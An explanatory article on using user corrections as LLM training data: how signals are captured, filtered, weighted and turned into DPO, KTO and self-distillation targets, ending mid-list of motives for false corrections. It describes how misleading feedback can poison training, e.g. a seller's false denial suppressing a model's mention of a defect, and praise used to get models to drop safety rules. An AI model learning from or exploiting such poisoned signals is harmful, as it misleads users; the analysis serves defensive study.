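# User corrections as training data: the incentives they create and how to guard against false ones

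## How user corrections reach a model's training

A user correction is a signal from a user that an AI system's output was wrong, with some indication of what would have been right. Examples include a programmer telling a coding assistant "we write dates the other way round" and an editor rewriting a paragraph that an assistant drafted. Corrections fix the job at hand for the user, and developers increasingly use them as data to train later versions of their models.

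Training sets a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then adjust it with smaller, more selective sets of examples in a phase called post-training, which is usually when they use corrections. Corrections are one kind of deployment feedback, which is any signal from real use that a developer can turn into training data, such as ratings, edits, follow-up messages, and whether the user kept the model's work. Paid annotators supply similar judgements. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe providers as currently drawing on both annotators and ordinary users, and periodically updating their models with the results.

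### Capturing a correction

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that prints invoice dates. The assistant writes one that prints 3 April 2026 as 04/03/2026, while the rest of the project uses 2026-04-03. The user types "wrong date format, it should be year-month-day" and fixes the line by hand. Companies' pipelines differ, but a company generally captures corrections like this one, interprets and filters them, converts those it keeps into training targets, and uses them to update the model's parameters. It then evaluates the updated model and releases it.

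Which corrections can reach training depends on what the product records. GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on interaction data from its individual plans unless users opt out. The data includes outputs the user accepted or modified, inputs and surrounding code, chat, and thumbs ratings. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), when a user clicks a thumbs button, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. Training needs this context because a correction such as "Wrong date format" is useless without the code it refers to.

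The user in the example left two traces, a message and an edit, and could have left others. They carry quite different amounts of information:

- A rating, such as a thumbs-down, shows that something went wrong but not what.
- An edit contains the replacement. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats edits as a natural product of coding and writing assistants, and the same edit can serve as a preference between two versions, as a text to imitate, or as a basis for a score.
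- A follow-up message may explain the problem, but a person or another model has to interpret it.
- A behavioural signal comes from what the user does with the output, for instance deleting the code an hour later.

Behavioural signals take the least effort to collect and are the easiest to misread. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified code editor that reports a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab, and as rejected when the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass. The training run uses that report directly as its reward, so a user who stops to answer the phone is counted as having rejected the code.

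### Reading and filtering the signal

Most work on follow-up messages starts from a scheme in Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). They divided negative feedback into four categories and counted instances of each by hand in 223 English conversations from a public chat collection. The example messages below illustrate their scheme using the invoice function.

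| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "Print the invoice dates as year, month, day." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error | Objects without saying what would be right | "That date is wrong." | 13 |
| Pointing out an error with a fix | Objects and supplies the remedy | "Wrong date format, it should be year-month-day." | 18 |
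| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | "Is that month first or day first?" | 24 |

Nine cases of praise bring the total to 101. Messages with a fix, the most informative kind, appeared 18 times in 223 conversations. Only these are plainly corrections, though a rephrased request often amounts to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that praise is rare because users gain very little from thanking the model, whereas correcting it helps them get a better answer.

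Explicit feedback is scarce in larger samples too. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Estimates depend on how feedback is defined. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations turn by turn, some from WildChat, and found feedback in more than half of the user messages at later turns. They counted rephrasings and requests for clarification as feedback, and their figure describes later turns rather than a random sample of messages, which probably explains much of the gap. Either way, a developer who wants corrections has to separate them from many ordinary requests.

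No company can sort feedback by hand at scale, so models do it, and they make mistakes. The automatic method from 2024 flagged 134 pieces of feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, of which 58 were right, and it missed 43 of the 101 real ones. Peng and colleagues used a newer model and only three labels, and a manual check of 200 messages found the model highly accurate on the positive and negative labels. Finer categories are harder to distinguish. With the improved prompt from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini picked the right one of six labels 49% of the time on fully annotated conversations.

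Developers then filter out signals they don't want the model to learn from, such as feedback that doesn't apply to everyone who asks the same question. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't mean that every pasta recipe should be vegan. The researchers had a model classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users asking the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to all of them, and a human reviewer judged 86.1% of a sample of 165 classifications correct.

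The date complaint would probably fail this test, since another project may put the day first. But it also contains a lesson that applies across projects, which is to match the format already used in the surrounding files. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a pipeline has to work out both what each learned change is and under which conditions it should apply.

Another reason to filter is that some negative feedback is directed at good answers, as when users complain about a model's proper refusal of a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues checked for such complaints while building a reward model, a network that scores answers. They repaired about 572 labels, against a final dataset of some 186,000 examples. With the repair, the smaller of their two models picked the proper refusal over the unsafe answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without it. But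 the repair also made the model less reliable at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal (72.0%, compared with 97.0% without it). Changing roughly 0.3% of the labels had a very large effect, which suggests that where feedback involves refusals, a small filtering decision can matter more than a great deal of extra data.

### From signal to training target

The corrections that are kept must then be turned into training examples. One common form is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built such pairs from complaints in WildChat. GPT-4 first marked the messages that expressed dissatisfaction. The conversation before the criticised answer became the prompt, and the criticised answer became the dispreferred one. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote the preferred answer, following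 that summary and a fixed instruction to be safe. The procedure yielded 20,281 examples from 148,715 conversations.

For the invoice function, the summary might be "use year-month-day dates", and the preferred answer would be a rewritten function. The user never sees or approves that function, and the training data reflects another model's interpretation of the complaint.

Pairs of answers can train a reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score, higher if people are likely to approve of it. The standard assumption is that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if the first answer scores 2 points higher. Peng and colleagues instead trained their reward model on four ordered grades, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), with error corrections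 at 2.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting version, because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data.

RLHF is one form of preference tuning, the general name for training that makes approved outputs more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the update. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$,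 gives to that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ the probability under the frozen copy. The natural logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that answer, written $r_\theta(x,y)$, measures how much likelier training has made it. It is zero at the start, positive if the answer has gained probability and negative if it has lost some. DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

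Here $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the dispreferred one. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger value of the positive constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the year-first function gains probability relative to the original one.

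During training, the size of the push from each pair varies in proportion to $\sigma(\beta[r_\theta(x,y_l)-r_\theta(x,y_w)])$, which starts at 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, this factor falls to roughly 0.27 once training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 22,000. The factor rises towards 1 if other examples have pushed the model the opposite way. DPO therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the updated model still ranks in the wrong order.

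Live products mostly yield a single verdict on a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed an objective for that case, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose theory of how people value gains and losses it borrows from:

$$L_{\text{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y)-z_0\,]\big)&\text{if users approved of } y\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z_0-r_\theta(x,y)\,]\big)&\text{if they disapproved}\end{cases}$$

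The symbols $x$, $y$, $D$, $r_\theta$ and $\sigma$ mean the same as in DPO, and $\beta$ again controls how quickly the effect levels off. Training adjusts the model to raise the value $v$. The weights for desirable and undesirable answers are $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to $y$. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r_\theta$ over answers the updated model would itself produce. This average, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures the model's general drift. An approved answer counts as an improvement only if its probability rises by more than that drift.

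KTO and DPO differ in how they handle examples the model keeps getting wrong. In KTO, an answer whose $r_\theta$ is very far from $z_0$, in either direction, has almost no further influence on the parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as some protection against mislabelled feedback, but acknowledge that it can also keep the model from learning hard but necessary examples. The choice of objective therefore affects how much a disputed correction changes the model, even before anyone assigns the correction a weight. A thumbs-down alone also doesn't record the user's fix. KTO uses it to make the month-first function less likely, but the year-first version enters the training data only if the pipeline adds the user's edited code as a separate, approved example.

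After updating the model, the developer evaluates it and then releases it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automated tests, hands-on checks by experts, safety evaluations and trials on a small share of users among the steps before a ChatGPT update goes out. These tests are good at catching broad damage, but they are unlikely to include this user's invoices, so a single wrong lesson about date formats could easily go undetected.

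### Four ways to privilege a signal

Some training data has more influence than the rest, and a privileged signal is data that a developer has given such influence on purpose or through the design of the pipeline. A generic training loss shows where it can come from:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, which is high when the model does badly on it, and $w_i$ is that example's weight. The last term penalizes moving away from the old model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is schematic, since DPO and KTO build the comparison with the old model into each $\ell_i$ instead of adding it as a separate term.

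The obvious way to give a correction more influence is to raise its weight, $w_i$. KTO's $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ do this for whole classes of feedback, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to more extreme ratings. They also recommend balancing the classes so that approved answers carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of disapproved ones. In a log with WildChat's ratio of 17 complaints to each piece of praise, that rule would give each piece of praise 17 to 25 times the weight of a complaint. Examples can therefore get extra weight because their class is rare, without anyone having judged them more trustworthy.

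Selection determines which examples enter the sum. Peng and colleagues discarded the messages that remained neutral after their refinements, which is the same as setting $w_i$ to zero. This gave every remaining example more influence. Putting ten copies of a correction in the dataset has the same effect on the sum as giving it a weight of ten.

A correction can also set the training target directly, by changing what $\ell_i$ measures. A thumbs-down makes one answer less likely without specifying which other answer should become more likely, whereas the user's edited line provides the replacement. A complaint can also provide a target, even if nobody writes out the fix. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train the model towards the answer it would have given had it seen the user's follow-up message in advance.

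Finally, a signal can reach the model sooner. The formula leaves out time because it covers a single round of training, but training happens in successive rounds. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding tool Cursor can ship a new version every five hours. An early correction shapes the answers that later users see and react to. If the developer then takes the updated model as the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the penalty for moving away from it begins to preserve whatever the correction changed.

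### What a correction is about

The pipeline handles the date complaint as one example among many, but corrections differ in what could make them true. An intent correction, such as "our invoices use year-month-day", is about what this user wanted from this task. The user is the best authority on that, and the main danger is applying it to other people. A factual correction is about the world. If the assistant had written %M for the month in Python's date-formatting code, the user could object that %M gives minutes and %m gives months, and anyone could check that in the documentation. A norm correction, such as "don't rewrite files I didn't ask you to touch", is about how the model should behave or judge, for this user or for everyone. People may reasonably disagree about norms, so looking something up won't settle whether the correction is right.

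A false correction points away from the right answer, by mistake or on purpose. Corrections can express a preference, a factual claim, or a rule of conduct, and each kind requires a different way of detecting false ones. A single comment can contain all three. "Wrong format, ISO 8601 puts the year first, and you should have looked at the other files before guessing" expresses a preference about this project, a checkable claim about an international standard, and a rule of conduct, none of which a thumbs-down on the same answer would record.

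## Why corrections are given extra weight

Developers who give corrections more influence than other data usually rely on some mix of four claims. Corrections show where the model fails. They contain knowledge that the user has and the trainer lacks. Making one takes some effort, so users probably mean them. And they show how to change the answer, whereas a rating shows only whether it was good or bad. All four claims have some truth, but how well they hold varies greatly between intent, factual and norm corrections.

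### Whether corrections mark the model's failures

Most failures draw no correction. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model annotate 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failures were visible in 12% and mixed in 9%. This is partly because many people in the sample sent one message and left, but half of the failures were invisible even in longer conversations. Newer models failed much less often when they answered a sample of the same opening messages. Most of their failures were still invisible, but that was nearly guaranteed because no user could reply in this test.

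In one common pattern of unnoticed failure, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In another, it answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant. A developer who gives corrections extra weight therefore trains most on the mistakes users can spot and less on the convincing ones.

An answer that draws an objection isn't necessarily wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position. Users pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. Whether the assistant was right made less difference. After a challenge, users pushed back 19.3% of the time when a model judge rated the assistant's position correct and 23.8% when it rated it incorrect. After an endorsement, the figures were 7.2%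 and 12.2%. The comparison was exploratory, and correctness mattered more when a second model relabelled 144 of the challenges (users pushed back 14% of the time when the assistant was rated correct and 27% when it was rated incorrect). Even so, people seem to object to disagreement at least as readily as to error.

Users also complain about answers that the developer wants the model to give, including the proper refusals behind the labels that Peng and colleagues repaired. Giving these complaints extra weight would favour the user's preference over the developer's where the two disagree. Such complaints are a small share of all complaints. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. The share was about the same whether or not users had complained.

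Liu and colleagues also used training to test whether complaints point to a model's weak spots. If they do, training on the prompts that drew complaints should help more than training on random prompts. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to both sets of prompts, without seeing the complaints, and trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, Vicuna scored higher with the prompts that had drawn complaints, while Mistral scored higher with the random ones. On WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users, the random prompts led to higher scores in all four comparisons, three times by less than a point. The complaints did little to locate the weaknesses that these benchmarks measure.

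### What the user knows

The claim about private knowledge is easiest to defend when a correction concerns what the user wants. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from the shopping assistant of the Chinese retailer JD.com. In one conversation, a shopper looking for a men's outfit insisted on same-day delivery, but the assistant offered four outfits that would all arrive the next day. The shopper left without buying anything.

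Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort 8,249 usable reactions into four types. In about two thirds, the shopper stated a requirement the assistant could have inferred from the shopper's profile, the conversation or common sense. Almost a quarter were bare rejections. In 8%, the shopper objected that the assistant had ignored something already said, and in the remaining 2%, the shopper compared products.

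The large first group does not fully fit the idea that users supply what nobody else could know. The shopper stated the requirement, but the assistant could have worked it out beforehand, so the lesson can carry over to other shoppers. After training, the model has to produce the better answer without seeing the user's reply. If the request contains no hint of what the user wanted, the model can learn at most to guess.

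Training Qwen3-8B on these reactions raised the share of test cases in which a model judge considered the shopper's problem solved from 54% to 60%. Among the types with a reasonable number of test cases, the gain was largest for requirements the assistant could have inferred. Training on reactions alone produced no gain for complaints about ignored instructions, though there were only 65 of those cases. Training on purchases instead raised the share of problems solved less, to 57%, but improved recommendations much more. The item the shopper eventually bought came first in the assistant's list 41% of the time, up from 27%, whereas training on reactions raised that figure only to 28%. What people say and what they buy evidently carry different information, and a developer who favours corrections over behaviour would lose some of it.

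### Effort, sincerity and unfinished edits

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* gives the usual reason for giving corrections extra weight, which is that users put effort into them. A person who edits a drafted email needs the email, so it is reasonable to assume that the edit is of decent quality. Paid annotators have no personal interest in the questions whose answers they compare, and their work usually needs checking.

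This is a sensible starting assumption, but the user's stake is in getting the email right, and they have no comparable stake in what the next version of the model learns from the correction. Effort is also weak evidence of accuracy, because people who are mistaken or trying to mislead the model will make an effort too.

Effort has another consequence, which is that people stop editing once the text is good enough. The same work analyses this mathematically. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user with task $x$ edits the answer $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi_\star$ be an ideal model, defined as one whose answers need as little editing as possible without straying too far from the starting model. The central assumption is

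$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

The argument assumes that if the ideal model is four times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users are four times as likely to edit $y$ into $y'$ as to do the reverse. It also assumes that users always have at least probability $\gamma$ of jumping straight to the best answer. Under these assumptions, a round of editing shrinks the gap between the model's answers and the ideal ones to at most $1-\gamma$ of its former size. With $\gamma=0.2$, up to 80% of the gap may remain. A model that imitates the edited text then inherits most of the original faults, even though the edited version is better than the draft.

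Experiments with simulated users partly confirmed this. Thorough users edited for all their preferences, and light users edited for a random selection of them. The measure was how much a thorough user had to edit after training, relative to the length of the answer. For summaries, it began at about 0.95. Imitating thorough edits reduced it to 0.54, while imitating light edits left it at 0.93. Treating light edits as preferences reduced it to 0.83, but doing the same with thorough edits raised it to 1.08, in a set-up where preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves. Adding the two objectives together worked best by far, with 0.21 for thorough edits and 0.36 for light ones. An edit thus seems to be more useful when training treats it as both an example and a comparison.

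In this theory, the ideal model depends entirely on what users leave unedited. If most users changed a true sentence into a false one, the ideal model would write the false one. That is acceptable for the tone of an email, where nothing else could define the right answer, but it means the theory can't justify giving extra weight to edits about facts.

### How a reply becomes a signal for every token

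The strongest technical reason for favouring corrections is that they identify what to change. A thumbs-down applies to an entire answer, even if only one phrase was at fault. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to extract the more specific information in corrections without anyone writing a corrected answer.

The method is a form of self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher is given information that the student isn't, which researchers call "privileged information". Here, that information is the user's next message.

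Write $x$ for the conversation up to and including the request, $y$ for the model's answer and $o$ for the user's reply. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. The procedure first computes the probability of every token in $y$ given $x$. It then runs the model again on the same answer, with a note after the request that presents $o$ as a future message from the user and tells the model to let it guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new in this second run. It only assigns fresh probabilities to the tokens of the old answer. For the token in position $i$, write $p_i$ for its probability in the first run, given the tokens before it, and $p_i^{o}$ for the same probability in the second run. The comparison is

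$$A_i=\log\frac{p_i^{o}}{p_i}$$

This log-ratio is the token's advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much better or worse a choice was than expected. The advantage is positive for tokens that became more likely once the reply was added to the context and negative for those that became less likely, and the update raises or lowers their future probability accordingly.

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." To illustrate with invented probabilities, the model might give "YES" a probability of 0.90 in the first run and 0.95 in the second, for an advantage of about +0.05. A compliant model would have stopped after "YES", so the comma's probability might fall from 0.60 to 0.03, for an advantage of about −3.0. The probability of "water"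 might fall only from 0.50 to 0.40, for an advantage of about −0.22, because the comma is already there in the second run and something has to follow it. The update would barely affect "YES" but strongly discourage continuing after it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the "YES" as well.

This update is equivalent, on average over the answers the model writes, to pulling its next-token probabilities towards those it has with the reply in view. The loss is the sum over positions of the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

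$$L(\theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P_i\,\|\,\bar P_i^{o}\big)$$

Here $P_i$ covers every token the model could have written in position $i$ without seeing the reply, and $P_i^{o}$ covers the same tokens with the reply in view. The bar means that training treats $P_i^{o}$ as a fixed target during each update. The method needs no reward model, labels or classifier to find the corrections. Replies unrelated to the answer have little effect. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout. When a user asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative advantages.

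### What training on replies achieved

Kleine Buening and colleagues started with WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations with signs of dissatisfaction, and kept the roughly 14,000 that contained a follow-up message. They trained four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 50,000 or so combinations of context, answer and reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the method only approximates the version described above, because the four models learned from reactions to other models' text.

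The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model, and IFEval measures how well the tested model follows checkable instructions. The hard prompts come from ArenaHard and mostly involve coding and maths. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
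|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts, a relative loss of about 13% on coding and maths. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to use the reply, so the signal is weaker or less stable. When they trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged text, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the gains elsewhere don't come from copying GPT's answers.

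They also trained Qwen3-8B on a random WildChat sample of the same size, which is close to a direct test of whether selecting conversations with feedback is worthwhile. With the random sample, it scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval and 13.4 on the hard prompts, compared with 51.9 and 15.5 with the selected conversations. Selection helped this one model, but by only a point or two on most measures.

### Whose reward the method maximises

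Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of the user who replied. They assume that users choose messages according to how much they stand to gain from them:

$$p(o\mid x,y)\propto p(o\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y,o)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y,o)$ is the user's reward from sending $o$ after receiving $y$. They also assume that the model reasons backwards from the reply by Bayes' rule, favouring the answers that would best explain why the user sent it. Write $\pi(y)$ for the model's probability of giving the answer $y$ to this request, and $\pi^{o}(y)$ for that probability with the reply in view. The assumption is then

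$$\frac{\pi^{o}(y)}{\pi(y)}=\frac{p(o\mid x,y)}{p(o\mid x)}$$

Substituting one into the other and averaging over the replies the user might send gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{\pi^{o}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

The left side is the advantage of the whole answer. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is the user's average reward for that answer and $Z$ is a normalising term. Since $Z$ also varies with the answer, the match with the user's reward isn't exact even under these assumptions.

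The derivation doesn't refer to the truth or to other users. If the user is lying, the equations still apply, but $r$ becomes whatever reward makes the lie worth telling. Suppose an assistant correctly mentions a defect in a product, and the seller replies that the defect doesn't exist. The more the model accepts this reply in the second run, the more training lowers the probability of the words describing the defect. The method then trains the model to serve the seller, and its effect is concentrated on the words the seller wanted removed.

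The main protection is that the model might still describe the defect after seeing the denial, in which case the log-ratios stay near zero and it learns little. But the second run includes an instruction to let the reply guide the answer, which weakens this protection.

How well models handle pushback also depends on how much room they have to reason. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions and then faced pushback. With replies limited to 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and gave up 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of the wrong ones. Across the models and question sets in the study, longer replies raised the share of wrong answers corrected by 6 to 31 percentage points and changed the share of right answers given up by no more than about 5 points. A second run over an existing answer gives the model no room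 to reason, because the text is already set.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones, and suggest adding principles to the note for interpreting feedback. Their personalisation experiments show how quickly one consistent user can change a model. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after only 50 interactions. When the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new one.

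### Separating the verdict from the direction

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts two signals from whatever follows an agent's action, such as a user's reply or an error message. For the evaluative signal, a judge model rates the action as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. The directive signal captures how the action should have been different, as when a user writes "you should have checked the file first". If the judge finds a meaningful correction in the reply, it condenses the correction into a short hint, and the token probabilities the agent's model produces with the hint in its context become the training target. A reply such as "Thanks, looks good" produces a rating but no hint.

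The hint is text that a developer could inspect or reject. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method lacks this checkpoint because a raw reply influences the teacher without anyone stating what lesson it contains.

Wang and colleagues compared verdicts and directions using simulated users who shared one model. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted the sessions it took until the model met each user's preference unprompted three times in a row. It took an average of 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with verdicts alone and 29.7 with directions alone. Wang and colleagues explain that directions carry more information per message but occur in fewer messages.

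The quality of the hint mattered too. In a second experiment with a larger model, carefully selected hints cut the average to about 12.5 sessions, from 15.8 for verdicts with no hints. Hints chosen at random from the candidates were no better than none, averaging 16.1 sessions. Wang and colleagues also had to cap how far a hint could shift any single token, because some shifts were extreme enough to destabilise training.

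The simulated users in these experiments always asked for what their instructions specified, so they were sincere by design. Real users may be less helpful in other ways. The main simulator in Huang's study, built on a GPT model, disputed 49% of the challenges that the judge rated incorrect and 21% of those it rated correct, a much wider gap than real people showed. If other simulators do the same, experiments that use them will make corrections look more accurate than they are.

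### When the direction doesn't help

The evidence from real conversations is less favourable. In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini the users' complaints, had it rewrite the answers that prompted them, and trained the same two models on the results. If the content of feedback helps, these models should perform better than the ones trained on answers written without it.

Training on users' complaints generally improved scores on the short questions in MT-Bench. With WildChat data, Vicuna's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32, while LMSYS data gave Vicuna a small gain and Mistral none. On the longer WildBench requests, using the complaints lowered scores in all four comparisons, with the largest drop, from 51.7 to 31.8, for Mistral with WildChat data. Liu and colleagues suggest one possible reason: WildBench requests are already clear and detailed,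 so training a model to meet demands that the user made only later may teach it to depart from the prompt.

Their results and those of Kleine Buening and colleagues aren't directly comparable, since the models, methods and benchmarks differ, but both show losses in similar areas. Training on replies from ordinary users appears to improve form and responsiveness fairly reliably, but it sometimes makes the model worse at hard problems.

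Some of the damage may come from unintended lessons. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* warns that correcting one factual error can also shift an answer's organisation, detail or style. It proposes separating required fixes from optional refinements. Only the fixes shape the model's default behaviour, and an extra term in the loss keeps that behaviour close to what it was without the feedback. *CARE* (2026) goes further, describing a system for customer-service agents that uses only confirmed failures. For each failure, the system finds the model's earliest wrong decision and produces a checked fix for it. It ignores the later turns because a model that had decided correctly would never have reached them.

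Verifying corrections may not be enough either. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a pilot in which two Qwen3 models trained on corrections that a checker had confirmed as right. The models became better at predicting the corrections but not reliably better at recovering from errors, and their broader accuracy sometimes fell. The pilot held out only 25 and 20 questions, most of which the models could already answer, so it shows little more than that the benefit isn't automatic.

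There is no theory yet of when detailed feedback should beat a simple score. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) arrange training methods by how much of a written critique they preserve, from the full text down to a single number. They point out that the methods that preserve the most also risk teaching a model to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones.

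### Which corrections earn the extra weight

The case for extra weight is strongest for intent corrections. When a user objects to the date format on an invoice, the answer has failed by the only standard that applies, which is what the user wanted, and the user wants the invoices to come out right. Training can also use the direction of the correction as it stands. The shopping data suggest that an intent correction generalises to other users when the context already contained a clue to what the user wanted. Without such a clue, the extra weight belongs in that user's own settings or personal version of the model.

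The argument for extra weight is much weaker for factual corrections. A user who has just run the code and seen it crash knows something the trainer doesn't and can usually paste the error message, but one who merely disagrees has no such advantage. Huang's figures suggest that disagreement prompts a large share of objections. A sincere error trains the model in the wrong direction as efficiently as a lie, so the precision of token-level training becomes a drawback when the correction is wrong. A factual correction still helps identify a claim worth checking, but any extra weight should depend on the result of the check.

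Norm corrections differ in whom they are meant to apply to. "Don't rewrite files I didn't ask you to touch" works like an intent correction when it applies only to the person who said it. As a rule for everyone, it is one user's opinion, however sincere and specific. Users' approval can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in both of their collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In LMSYS, many of these prompts came from people using praise to try to get a model to drop its safety rules. WildChat's praised prompts were also the best written on average, so praise there often did reward good work.

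For norms of this general kind, feedback from many people may be more useful than insistent feedback from a few. Peng and colleagues found that, with the amount of data held constant, reward models performed consistently better when the feedback came from ten times as many people. Giving extra weight to a few insistent users would work against that.

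## How extra weight changes what users report

When corrections count for more in training, people who want to change the model for everyone have more reason to send misleading ones. The argument for extra weight depends on the assumption that users would send the same corrections whatever the developer did with them. That is a fair assumption about someone who only wants their invoices fixed, but not about someone who wants to change the model.

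### Why a user might send a misleading correction

Suppose a coding assistant writes correct code for printing dates, and a user says it is wrong. At least five motives could lie behind the message:

- An honest mistake: the user thinks %M stands for the month.
- A sincere minority view: the user wants the day first, and most other users don't.
- Exaggeration: the user slightly prefers the day first but writes that any other format is unacceptable.
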